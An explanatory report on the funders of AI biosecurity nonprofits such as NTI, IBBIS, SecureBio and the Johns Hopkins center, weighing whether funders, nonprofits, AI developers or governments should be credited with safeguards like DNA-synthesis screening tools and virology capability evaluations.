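# Who pays for AI biosecurity nonprofits and evaluators, and who should be credited with their work

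## The organisations, their funders and what "originating" can mean

AI-enabled biological risk is the danger that an AI model helps someone make or release a harmful pathogen, either by coaching them through laboratory work or by designing new biological sequences. A safeguard is any measure meant to make that less likely. Capability evaluations test how far a model could help a person with dangerous biology. Synthesis screening applies at the point where a digital design becomes physical material. Companies that make DNA to order check each order, and the customer who placed it, for signs of danger. Standards, guidance and laws on evaluations or screening also count as safeguards.

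AI developers (the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and governments do some AI biosecurity work. A few nonprofits do much of the rest. Many of their known grants come from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A few other funders also support them, and the OpenAI Foundation joined in 2026. So it is not obvious who should be credited when a nonprofit releases a test or a screening tool.

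### Five organisations

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is an American nonprofit that started with a focus on nuclear weapons and now also runs a biosecurity programme, NTI | bio. Its *AIxBio Global Forum* brings together more than 25 people from AI developers, DNA companies, universities and biosecurity groups. The forum has two working groups, one on AI tools for biological design and the other on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. By NTI's count, fewer than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse.

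The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is a Swiss foundation that grew out of NTI's programme. It maintains a free DNA-screening tool, works on technical standards for screening and tries to get more synthesis companies to screen. AI is relevant to its work because protein-design models can redesign a dangerous protein until its sequence no longer looks like the original, and IBBIS has worked with Microsoft researchers on detecting such redesigns.

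The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in the university's school of public health in Baltimore, does policy research. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), by two of its staff, Mehta and Hopkins, traces twenty years of American screening policy and argues for enforceable rules, partly because AI now bears on nearly every step of making a biological weapon. The center also publishes a guide to the available screening tools, including IBBIS's.

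SecureBio mainly does two things. It builds early warning of new pathogens from genetic sequencing, and its AI team writes capability evaluations, the best known of which is the Virology Capabilities Test. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), written by SecureBio's executive director and its director of AI, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited the team's evaluations in model documentation or risk frameworks. The team also helps make models safer by giving developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data.

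The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks, including those in AI and biosecurity. It mostly produces policy advice, and the effect of advice on any particular safeguard is harder to trace than that of software. Open Philanthropy's list of biosecurity grants includes one to the centre for general support.

### From donor to nonprofit

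The largest known source of money is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, but staff at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, have found and chosen most of the grants relevant here. GiveWell (2017) explains in *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* that the organisation began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017.

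Coefficient Giving adopted its new name on 18 November 2025. Its press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025) presented the change as a move from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to advising several. Its former programmes became funds that other donors can join. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes the organisation as having worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. That description probably still fits the biosecurity grants better than the new one, since The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the money from outside donors had gone mostly to global health.

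According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a grant usually begins with one employee, the grant investigator, who identifies a possible recipient, has a first conversation with them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they think the idea is worth pursuing, the investigator spends one to three months on it (four to six for complex or multi-year commitments) and asks the recipient what it wants to do, why that would matter and what it could do with larger or smaller sums. A typical investigation takes about 20 hours of the recipient's time. The investigator then argues the case in a longer note to a manager and senior leadership, who decide within a week or two whether to give conditional approval. Occasionally they want changes first, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire.

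Coefficient Giving then generally recommends the grant to a separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which carries out legal checks and makes the formal award. The payer may legally refuse, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and most of the exceptions came from recipients who asked to cancel or postpone. The phrase "recommended a grant", which appears throughout Open Philanthropy's pages, therefore describes the real decision, and the investigator and the approvers are the people who chose the project.

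After the recipient gets the money, the investigator commonly checks in about every six months. Most recipients don't have to submit a formal written report. Near the end of the grant, an eligible recipient goes through a new and often quicker investigation, which covers its progress since the last grant and the case for another.

An older account, which Open Philanthropy updated in March 2017, describes a "50/40/10 rule" for how much freedom programme officers had in making grants. For at least half of an officer's grantmaking, Tuna, then the organisation's president, and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, had to understand and accept the case for each grant. For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% could fail both tests, subject to basic checks. This matters for credit because Tuna was both a donor and one of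 the two people who signed off grants, so donor and grantmaker were less separate than the organisation chart suggests. A specialist could also back a project that neither of the two would have chosen. Today the team on Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* fund has eleven people, so a small group makes many of the decisions about this field.

The two accounts also differ on how staff find recipients. In the older one, staff often heard of projects when people in the field told them of someone who needed money, and went looking themselves mainly when they had a specific project or unusual angle in mind. In the current one, staff typically identify most recipients directly. This is some evidence that the funder has become more active, but finding an organisation is different from inventing its project, and recipients still describe the work they want to pursue.

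### Kinds of payment

Money reaches these organisations on different terms, and the terms affect how much of the result a payer could have shaped.

General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy gave general support to SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. A project grant ties the money to a stated purpose. One Open Philanthropy grant paid SecureBio to compare AI models with teams of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, after an earlier comparison with virologists working alone. A funder that makes a grant like this has at least agreed to a particular study, rather than only choosing an organisation to support.

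A funder can give unrestricted money and still know what it will buy, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. IBBIS, for example, started on an unrestricted grant, but Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* describes the DNA-screening tool as IBBIS's first major project. Whoever paid to set IBBIS up very likely expected it to work on the tool.

An intermediary funder grants or directs other people's money. Examples include Coefficient Giving, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and Sentinel Bio. Hertz Foundation's *Claire Qureshi, MBA*, a profile of Sentinel Bio's chief executive, describes it as a philanthropic fund for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Qureshi is also a member of NTI's forum, so funders and recipients do meet there. AI developers can fund an intermediary too. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement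 of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* explains that leading developers and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund together in late 2023. That fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. When an intermediary is involved, "who paid" can mean either the people whose money it was or the people who decided where it went.

Payment for services is the most ordinary of these arrangements. SecureBio announced a three-year contract to supply biological evaluations for enforcing the EU's AI Act, as part of a consortium led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI (*SecureBio Selected to Develop Bio-Evals for the European Commission*, 2026). It already had a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio also licenses its evaluations to several AI developers. Grantmakers sometimes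 buy services too. Open Philanthropy once recommended a contract, rather than a grant, for an economic analysis of making food by gas fermentation.

The type of payment alone doesn't show who started a piece of work. A customer who writes the specification has some claim to the idea, but the European Commission is paying partly for the Virology Capabilities Test, which existed before the contract.

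### Four senses of "originating"

In this report, the originating actor is the party without whose initiative a safeguard would not have begun. That initiative could be having the idea, paying for the work, building the safeguard, or putting it into force by requiring or using it. People don't usually distinguish these roles in everyday talk, and often that does no harm because one party filled all four. In the cases covered here, the roles are split between parties, and IBBIS's screening tool is a good example.

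The tool is called the Common Mechanism, or Commec. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the three checks it runs on DNA orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA). First, it compares the order with a database of sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Second, it finds the organism whose published DNA or protein most closely matches the order and checks whether that organism is on international control lists. Third, for matches to listed organisms other than viruses, it clears genes with known harmless functions, such as those any bacterium needs to stay alive. The company decides what to do about orders that remain flagged. The software is free and runs on the company's own computers, so customers' sequences stay private.

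The idea of a free, shared tool for companies everywhere to check DNA orders came from an international working group that NTI and the World Economic Forum organised in 2020. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a separate history, gives the same origin. Credit depends on which idea is meant, because the idea of checking DNA orders at all is much older. Mehta and Hopkins trace it to a US government advisory board in 2006, and some companies were screening orders before the end of that decade.

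Wheeler and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, Effective Giving and The Peterson Foundation in the funding note to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The funder that starts a project need not be the one that keeps it going. According to IBBIS's 2026 funding appeal on Manifund, *Continued development of Commec*, NTI incubated the project and the unrestricted founding grant of 2023 then funded it, but IBBIS has never received money specifically for the tool. IBBIS warns that without new funds, the project will drop to maintenance mode in November 2026.

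Yet another group built the tool. A technical consortium that NTI assembled from industry, academia, philanthropy and international organisations guided the design from 2020 to 2023. IBBIS, which launched publicly in February 2024, took over the tool, and a small team there under Tessa Alexanian developed it until 2026.

No one has fully put Commec into force. Wheeler and colleagues noted in 2024 that no country legally required DNA companies to screen. That year the US government told recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that follow its screening framework, but a 2025 executive order called for a revised or replacement framework, which Mehta and Hopkins found was still pending in March 2026. British guidance is voluntary, and the EU's mandate is still a proposal. These measures also concern screening in general, not Commec specifically. For now, synthesis companies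 use Commec voluntarily, among them the large Chinese provider Dynegene.

So a working group had the idea for the tool, philanthropies paid for it, a consortium and a small software team built it, and companies, with some influence from governments, decide whether it is used for screening. NTI helped both to propose the tool and to build it, but these are still four separate roles, and identifying who filled one doesn't settle who filled the others.

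### The dispute

The sentence "nonprofits produced this safeguard" is true of who built Commec and largely true of who had the idea, but it leaves out the people who paid for the tool and the people who put it to use. The dispute is over whether that omission is harmless shorthand, as when a newspaper credits a laboratory with a discovery without mentioning the research council that funded it, or whether it hides the party that mattered most.

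Funders describe themselves both as originators and as backers of other people's initiative. In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving (2025) claims that "we jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", but in the same list of achievements it credits its grantees with having "led the charge" on American housing reform.

Which description fits a given safeguard depends largely on what prompted the grant. If a grantmaker saw a gap and looked for someone to fill it, the grantmaker initiated the work. If a nonprofit arrived with a plan that several funders would gladly have backed, the grant was closer to a service that another funder could have provided.

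There are three rival answers to the question of who originated this work. The first credits the funders, meaning donors and the grantmakers who direct their money. The second credits the nonprofits that worked out the ideas and built the tools. The third credits AI developers and governments, which commission evaluations, decide whether to act on the results, and alone can turn a voluntary practice into a rule.

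## The case that the funders are the originating actor

People who credit the funders don't usually deny that nonprofits did the work. They claim that a handful of donors and grantmakers decided there should be a field of this kind, and that the tests, tools and standards followed from that decision. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A few funders judged catastrophic biological risk important before most governments did.
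2. Those funders chose which groups would exist and which would grow.
3. The groups could not have worked at their present scale without that money.
4. In a field with so few funders, choosing whom to fund amounts to originating what the recipients produce.
5. So anyone who credits the nonprofits alone misnames the cause.

The conclusion as worded only denies that the nonprofits deserve all the credit, so the first three premises are nearly enough to establish it. The claim that funders are *the* originating actor is much stronger and needs the fourth premise.

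### An early judgement

Coefficient Giving says it began working on biosecurity five years before COVID-19. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*, the public write-up of an October 2017 grant, describes biosecurity as neglected, particularly with respect to global catastrophic risks (events severe enough to threaten civilisation as a whole).

Jaime Yassif, the programme officer who investigated that grant, later moved to NTI, and her biography there makes the claim most boldly. NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* says she recommended and managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, "which rebuilt the field". It credits those grants with new programmes at think tanks, training for future leaders, work in China and India, and "the emergence of a new discussion about global catastrophic biological risks". *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021),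 a witness biography for Congress, uses the same phrase about rebuilding the field.

NTI's claim is probably closer to a former grantmaker's account of her own work than to an independent judgement by NTI, because NTI was describing its own employee and people often draft their own biographies. Otherwise, this much credit from a recipient to its funder would be good evidence, since nonprofits have reason to claim achievements for themselves.

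The word "rebuilt" also implies that a field already existed. A US government advisory board took up the screening of DNA orders in 2006, and before Open Philanthropy hired her, Yassif had worked in two government departments on global health security and the oversight of threat-reduction programmes. Governments were already working on outbreaks and biological weapons, so the first premise is more plausible if it means only that funders were early to pay for work on the worst cases.

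The argument is even weaker for AI. The projects Open Philanthropy listed for the 2017 grant were biosecurity work in China, international norms for research that could be misused, and new ideas for disease surveillance. AI was central to the funder's case by the time of *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* (2026). So the early judgement helps explain why NTI had a larger biosecurity team when AI became a concern, but not who first thought of working on AI.

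### Which groups grew

NTI is an awkward example for the second premise. Former senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded it in 2001, long before Open Philanthropy existed, and Elizabeth Cameron began leading its biosecurity programme seven months before the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy chose to expand an existing programme. Even so, NTI said in the headline of its January 2018 press release that the money would "transform" its biosecurity mission (preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving $6M Grant to NTI*).

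IBBIS is a better example of a funder originating the work. In a 2026 appeal on Manifund, a site where projects ask donors for money, IBBIS says it was founded in 2023 "as one of Founders Pledge's 10 Biggest Bets", which is an unusual way for a nonprofit to describe its own creation. But NTI had already incubated the project, so Founders Pledge backed a plan that people had worked out in some detail.

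The third premise concerns scale, and most of the evidence for it comes from interested parties. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had the impression that NTI was unlikely to get much general support for biosecurity from anyone else over the next three years, though it expected others to pay for particular projects. The press release is consistent with this, since it also announced $250,000 from the Gates Foundation for a single project, an index of countries' readiness for outbreaks. But Open Philanthropy had just decided to fund NTI when it made this forecast, and the forecast was about what others would give when Open Philanthropy was already paying.

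The Manifund appeal shows more concretely what money changes. It seeks funding for the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group within IBBIS that decides which DNA sequences screening tools should treat as dangerous. Export-control lists mostly name whole organisms, but screening companies need to know which parts of an organism's DNA are dangerous. The consortium has classified over 1.1 million sequences.

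IBBIS's appeal on Manifund sets out three budgets for 2027. With $539,800, the consortium expects to have standards ready to support mandatory screening by the middle of the year. With $305,500, it expects to have them late in the year, and would slow its work on AI-assisted evasion of screening. With $162,500, it could keep going until the end of 2027. The difference between the first two budgets is only about half a year, even though a group asking for money has an incentive to make money sound decisive. Members also pay more than $100,000 a year in fees, and over 40 experts advise the consortium without paying to belong. It began as an informal research collaboration. Philanthropy seems to have made it larger and faster, and the third premise is no stronger than that.

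### The Green Revolution and the pill

Holden Karnofsky made the case for this kind of giving in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), an essay for Open Philanthropy. He argued that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good that philanthropy does, so a funder should be willing to fund projects that are more than 90% likely to fail if the possible gain is big enough. In an ideal "hit", the funder backs an important idea where "we see potential while most of the world does not", and gives more than any other major funder could.

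His examples came from history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farm yields in poor countries, and many people regard that research as the catalyst for the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops in the twentieth century. Katharine McCormick, advised by the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger, was by one historian's account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent money for decades to change the American legal profession, with no way to predict whether it would work.

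Karnofsky qualified his claim that philanthropy had played a major role in these stories with "if accurate". In a footnote, he raised survivorship bias, the danger of counting famous successes and forgetting similar bets that failed. He answered that the examples came from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists, which reduces the concern a little.

The current version is less careful. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* says that Rockefeller's investment "sparked the Green Revolution" and that McCormick's funding "led to the birth control pill". According to the notes to a 2018 interview with Karnofsky, available on Podchaser, the two breakthroughs "only happened when they did because of a philanthropist". This claim about timing is easier to believe than a claim that nobody would otherwise have made the breakthroughs.

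The new version adds the polio vaccine. The March of Dimes funded Jonas Salk's research, and that funding mattered, but most people would still say that Salk developed the vaccine. *Seven Philanthropic Wins* (Budiman, 2024), another Open Philanthropy list, includes Nunn-Lugar, the American programme to secure former Soviet weapons. It is named after two senators, one of whom co-founded NTI. A "philanthropic win" in this sense is a success to which donors contributed something important, though other people may well have started it.

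The pill best fits the funder view, because McCormick was reportedly the sole funder of the crucial step. But the comparison with biosecurity fails when it comes to measuring success. Farmers could measure a harvest, and doctors could see whether a contraceptive worked, but a safeguard against a catastrophic attack succeeds when nothing happens. A biosecurity funder can point to a tool or a test but has a much harder time showing that it was a hit. Coefficient Giving also lists one clear disappointment in this area. After COVID-19, its biosecurity team backed advocates for more pandemic preparedness, but the decision was up to legislators, and most of the proposed public money never came.

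### Foundations that build fields

Sociologists have studied whether foundations can create a network of organisations rather than just support the ones they find. Tim Bartley's *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007) examines forest certification, in which an independent body checks that timber comes from well-managed forests and lets the seller label it. Bartley argues that foundations had their main effect by building a field around certification and drawing very different groups into it, more than by moderating any one group. Nisbet (2018) builds on this in a study of climate philanthropy. He found that large American foundations were "far from being passive supporters" because they set priorities and promoted particular ideas, which brought otherwise unconnected organisations into a shared strategy.

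The grantmakers' own account of the forestry case, in Candid's *Managing a Funder Collaborative*, is useful because it shows who took each step. Fran Korten of the Ford Foundation, who had supported early certification work in Southeast Asia, came back to the United States in 1993 hoping to fund something similar. She began working with rural communities that were experimenting with the idea. Then SmartWood, a nonprofit that was one of the first in the world to certify lumber, asked her to pay for the first meeting of a network of interested groups, and she agreed at once.

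Korten brought in other foundations, and the group eventually grew to between 35 and 40 organisations. The grantmakers raised the money to create an American chapter of the international certification council and helped find people to run the new bodies. Michael Northrop of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund estimated that foundations had "catalyzed or provided funding to" ten or fifteen institutions. The area of certified forest in the United States grew from zero to more than 50 million acres in seven years.

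All of this supports the second and third premises. It supports the fourth less well, because nonprofits originated the certification scheme. Nonprofits, forest managers and landowners abroad had already written the standards, and SmartWood brought the plan for a network. But in the same field, funders originated the American buyers' group, at least in the sense of deciding that the United States should have one. Korten and Northrop noticed an English consortium of companies that bought certified wood, liked the idea of an American version, and helped to create it.

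The case carries over fairly well to DNA screening, which also relies on standards that companies adopt voluntarily and on experts who turn a broad aim into detailed rules. Biosecurity has fewer funders, so each one's choices probably matter more. The main reason for caution is that Candid's account comes largely from the grantmakers, who knew more about their own meetings and decisions than about what the nonprofits would have done without them.

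In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich criticises foundations as a form of private power that answers to neither voters nor customers. But he thinks they can justify themselves by paying for long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid. Governments can then take up the experiments that work. This fits the idea that funders move first, but it also gives the state a large part in the outcome, because governments decide which experiments to adopt.

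### People who changed sides

If a funder's staff go on to do the work it pays for, some of the ideas may have started with the funder. Yassif of Open Philanthropy is the main example. Before the October 2017 grant, she met Cameron and another NTI executive several times and commented on NTI's budget and its notes on proposed projects. NTI later announced a further $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and, in the same notice, that Yassif would join as a senior fellow to carry out the projects this money funded, including work to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

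Open Philanthropy names Claire Zabel, not Yassif, as the investigator of the grant that paid for Yassif's new projects. Another grant, in July 2018, came between the two. According to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, she joined in 2019, so she was on the staff by the time of the 2020 working group behind the shared screening tool. A former grantmaker may therefore have contributed to the idea, but this doesn't show that she did, or that she had formed the idea while at Open Philanthropy.

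An innocent explanation for the move is that very few people know this subject well. Yassif had worked with NTI once before, and also in government. Karnofsky wrote in *Hits-based Giving* that Open Philanthropy deliberately hired specialists with "deep experience and strong connections in a field", and that programme officers were therefore sometimes friends with the people best placed to receive grants. He recognised that this made it harder to be objective, but thought that a rule excluding friends would make the funder miss some of its best opportunities.

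Junior careers look similar. Chris Bakerlee, a biosecurity grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, went through a Johns Hopkins leadership programme (Coefficient Giving, *Chris Bakerlee*). His colleague Adin Richards left in 2024 for graduate study, returned in May 2026 and is working on a doctorate at Johns Hopkins (Coefficient Giving, *Adin Richards*). Janika Schmitt, a programme officer at Sentinel Bio, once held a fellowship at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (MATS, *Janika Schmitt*). Recruiters for these jobs would struggle to find candidates with no link to a recipient.

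Three more recent moves do less for the funder view than Yassif's:

- **Tessa Alexanian**, who led the work on IBBIS's screening tool, also helped to run its sequence consortium. IBBIS's appeal on Manifund describes her as "transitioning to Sentinel Bio", which also funds the consortium. She is moving from a recipient to a funder, so her expertise is going in the opposite direction from the one the argument needs. She had already worked with Coefficient Giving, according to MATS's *Tessa Alexanian*.
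- **Christian Ruhl** managed the global catastrophic risks fund at Founders Pledge and joined Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team in June 2025, as Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl* sets out. He went from one funder to another.
- **Jacob Trefethen** oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment in March 2026, a date that comes from Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm* (2026). But Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, puts him in charge of life sciences and curing diseases. Biosecurity belongs to a separate programme under Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

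The moves between funders matter more for how independent the funders are of one another than for who originated the safeguards.

### From choosing to originating

The fourth premise is the weakest. A person can pick a good architect and pay for a building without designing any of it, and Open Philanthropy's own principles also suggest that the ideas should come from the grantee. *Hits-based Giving* recommends backing strong leaders with few or no conditions, rather than paying unremarkable people to carry out plans the funder likes. Its ideal grant supports someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciate, so the grantee had the approach before the funding. The 2017 grant to NTI set aside $750,000 for projects that NTI had not yet thought of.

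A defender of the premise can reply that the architect comparison assumes a client who picks from existing plans. In a small field, people decide what to propose partly by looking at who might pay. Open Philanthropy reports that its interest in a cause is "a major driver of what sorts of giving opportunities we're able to find". If plans appear because a funder has shown interest, the funder has influenced what gets proposed before the first application arrives, even without dictating anything.

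A funder can also influence a field's direction through its choice of grantees. Open Philanthropy chose NTI in 2017 partly because it seemed "open to considering work focused on GCR prevention", meaning the prevention of global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy expected NTI to engage with the subject to some extent over the grant period, though it did not expect NTI to share its degree of focus. If a funder makes twenty choices like this across a field, the field will lean towards what the funder cares about, even if each recipient writes its own plans. Karnofsky wanted the strategy for each cause to rest largely with the one staff member who knew it best, so a single person could have had this effect.

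This is a good defence, but it supports a narrower claim than the premise. It makes a serious case that the funders originated the direction of the field, and perhaps its existence at anything like the present size. It doesn't show that they originated any particular safeguard. Nobody could have predicted the three checks in IBBIS's screening tool or the questions in SecureBio's virology test from knowing that a funder wanted more work on catastrophic biology.

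If choosing whom to fund amounts to originating what they produce, then funders also originate results that supporters of this premise may not want to attribute to them. Coefficient Giving lists among its best bets its support from 2017 for David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which went on to build the protein-design models ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion. Coefficient Giving claims only that its early funding "helped his lab expand and build" such tools. Under the premise, it would have originated those models, along with part of the problem that DNA screening now has to solve.

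## The case for crediting nonprofits, AI developers or governments instead

People who reject the argument for crediting funders disagree about who should get the credit instead. Some credit the nonprofits, arguing that money only lets their specialists work sooner or on a larger scale. Others credit the AI developers and governments that put this work into effect.

### The Johns Hopkins centre before 2015

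The best evidence for crediting nonprofits is when they began their work. D. A. Henderson, the doctor who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins centre in 1998, well before Open Philanthropy existed. Tuma, a writer for *Discover* magazine, asked him why he had focused on bioterrorism so early. Henderson replied that people had considered it improbable until 1995, and that the first of three events to change this was the Aum Shinrikyo cult's release of sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway.

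The US Department of Health and Human Services paid for the centre's first year. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, best known for supporting science, began funding the centre in 2000. Sloan's biosecurity programme ran from that year until 2010 and spent $44.1 million, only part of which went to the centre. Sloan also funded the development of Ready.gov (the US government's website on preparing for emergencies), Interpol's bioterrorism training for police, and an influential National Academies report on the misuse of biological research.

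Sloan describes its programme much as Yassif's biography describes Open Philanthropy's grants. It claims that the programme laid the foundation for the field and drew so much attention to biological threats that US biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a more obvious explanation for most of that rise. There is a book about the programme, Gronvall's *Preparing for Bioterrorism* (2012), but Gronvall worked at the centre, the centre published the book and Henderson wrote the foreword.

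The centre's work in these years quickly reached government. In June 2001 it helped run Dark Winter, an exercise in which senior figures role-played the response to a smallpox attack on the United States. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Our History* calls the exercise "highly influential" in the government's decision to stockpile smallpox vaccine. It also reports that two of the centre's studies became the basis for federal grant guidance to hospitals.

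These are the centre's own claims, but they have some support from a funder that had no reason to flatter its predecessors. In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), Open Philanthropy judged that the centre's record of influencing policy was strong in the late 1990s and early 2000s, though its staff had not checked this exhaustively and gave part of the credit to the government's interest in the subject after the anthrax attacks.

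Open Philanthropy saw less clear evidence of the centre's influence in the years before 2017. It blamed tight funding, heavy reliance on government grants and contracts, and waning official interest. If that is right, it counts against the strongest version of the nonprofit view, because the centre still had its expertise but got less done. But the centre was still operating seven years after Sloan's programme ended, on about $5.3 million a year, much of it from government.

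### Ted Turner's pledge

NTI's founding fits less well with the case for crediting nonprofits, because a donor took the first step. In spring 2000, CNN founder Ted Turner told Sam Nunn he was worried that people had stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons. He asked Nunn to help assess whether a private organisation could make a difference, according to an early NTI account reproduced in SourceWatch's *Nuclear Threat Initiative*. Nunn and Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary, then led a feasibility study. Turner and Nunn announced NTI in January 2001, and Turner pledged $50 million a year for five years, according to the Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*.

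Turner, the donor, was focused on nuclear weapons, and the biosecurity programme seems to have come from Nunn. In an interview with NTI (2021), Margaret Hamburg, who set up the programme, explained why an organisation whose founders were mainly concerned with nuclear threats came to work on biology. She said Nunn knew from his time in Congress how large the Soviet biological weapons programmes had been, and thought that advances in biology might put such weapons within reach of terrorists. Hamburg added the argument that NTI should also prepare for natural outbreaks, since many of the systems for detecting and responding to them are the same.

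So although Turner, the donor, started NTI, the idea for its biosecurity work came from the people running it. Hamburg was speaking to her own organisation twenty years later, so she may have simplified the story. But she had little reason to play down Turner's role, because he was still NTI's co-chair.

NTI also had much less to spend than Turner's $250 million pledge suggests. AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2002) says the pledge was AOL Time Warner stock then worth $250 million, and the shares had since lost nearly 80% of their value. NTI was short of cash and had spent about $37 million since January 2001, far below the announced rate. AccessWDUN had reported shortly before that Turner still intended to honour the pledge. Warren Buffett gave $2.5 million, which Nunn hoped would encourage other donors. In July 2003 NTI changed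 from a private operating foundation to a public charity, according to its *2003 Annual Report*.

### How far back the money goes

This history weakens the argument that paying for work amounts to originating it. If Open Philanthropy originated the work of the Johns Hopkins centre and NTI because it funded them from 2017, then Sloan and Turner have an earlier claim to it. The US health department's claim is earlier still, because it paid for the centre's first year.

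Earlier donors also paid for some of the evidence that persuaded a later one to fund the centre. In January 2005 the centre ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state responding to a smallpox attack. Sloan and NTI supported it. Twelve years later, Open Philanthropy listed Atlantic Storm among the centre's most valuable past work when it explained why the centre deserved a grant. NTI, which is counted as a recipient in the argument for crediting funders, was therefore a donor too.

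Open Philanthropy's early interest in biosecurity also owed something to Sloan. In July 2013, staff at GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, interviewed Paula Olsiewski of the Sloan Foundation as part of a first look at the field. GiveWell's *Paula Olsiewski, Program Director, Alfred P. Sloan Foundation* (2013) records that the topics included Sloan's work and the organisations active in biosecurity. *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski* (Berger and Rosenberg, 2013) summarises her comments on bioterrorism, natural pandemics and laboratory accidents. Asking an experienced funder for advice was sensible, but it makes it harder to credit Open Philanthropy with discovering a neglected problem.

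Someone who credits funders can accept all this and credit each donor with what its own money added. Turner would get credit for NTI's existence, and Open Philanthropy for NTI's later growth. This reply seems right to me, but it gives up the claim that any one funder originated the field. It also does little to support crediting nonprofits instead, since Sloan and Turner were funders too.

### Why the groups turned to AI in 2023

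Anyone who credits the nonprofits has to explain why such long-established organisations took up AI when they did. By late 2023, NTI was 22 years old and the Johns Hopkins centre was 25. NTI published a report on AI and the life sciences that October. The Johns Hopkins centre has worked extensively on the subject since that year, and in November 2023 it brought together officials from the White House and the British Cabinet Office with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies.

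The simplest explanation for why both groups turned to AI in 2023 is that the technology had changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 the following March, and anyone who studied the misuse of biology professionally had reason to ask what an attacker could learn from them. Events had also prompted Henderson's interest in bioterrorism. Open Philanthropy had been funding both groups since 2017, so its support alone can't explain the timing.

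But funders can affect which new dangers an organisation takes up. In 2017 Open Philanthropy complained that there had been "little to no recent work" on global catastrophic risks within biosecurity, and noted that the subject was a lower priority for the Johns Hopkins centre than for itself. Part of Open Philanthropy's grant went to an initiative on those risks. The centre's own history now lists its working paper defining "global catastrophic biological risks" as a milestone, and describes it as the first in the field. An old organisation seems to have changed its emphasis at least partly because a funder wanted it to.

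I would guess that new AI models explain the timing of the work, and that flexible money probably made it easier for the groups to respond. Specialists at the nonprofits can still be credited with working out what the danger was and what to do about it. But the work didn't arise entirely from within the nonprofits, since AI developers had built the systems that made the question urgent.

### The argument from uptake

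Those developers, along with governments, also decide what happens to a nonprofit's finished work. An evaluation might show that a model gives expert help with a dangerous virus, but that makes nobody safer unless the developer restricts the model or someone forces it to. Similarly, a screening standard has no effect at a DNA company that ignores it. On this argument, a report or software tool is only a proposal, and whoever acts on it turns it into a safeguard.

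NTI accepted much of this about its own work from the start. Its *2002 Annual Report* says that only governments have the money and legal authority for most work on reducing these threats, and concludes that "most important is what we can persuade others to do". NTI therefore ran demonstration projects, hoping that governments would copy them or pay for more.

In NTI's best-known early project, the usual roles were reversed, because a government had the plan and the nonprofit paid for a missing part of it. The US State Department was already funding a project to remove enough highly enriched uranium for two and a half bombs from a reactor near Belgrade, and it asked NTI for help. NTI committed $5 million to deal with the spent fuel and help close the reactor, which was critical to getting Yugoslavia's consent.

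An obvious objection to the argument from uptake is that acting on a proposal can be decisive even when someone else came up with it. A vaccine protects nobody until people take it, but the patients didn't invent it. The argument is much stronger when a developer or government asked for the work in the first place, and there are good examples of both.

### Anthropic and Gryphon Scientific

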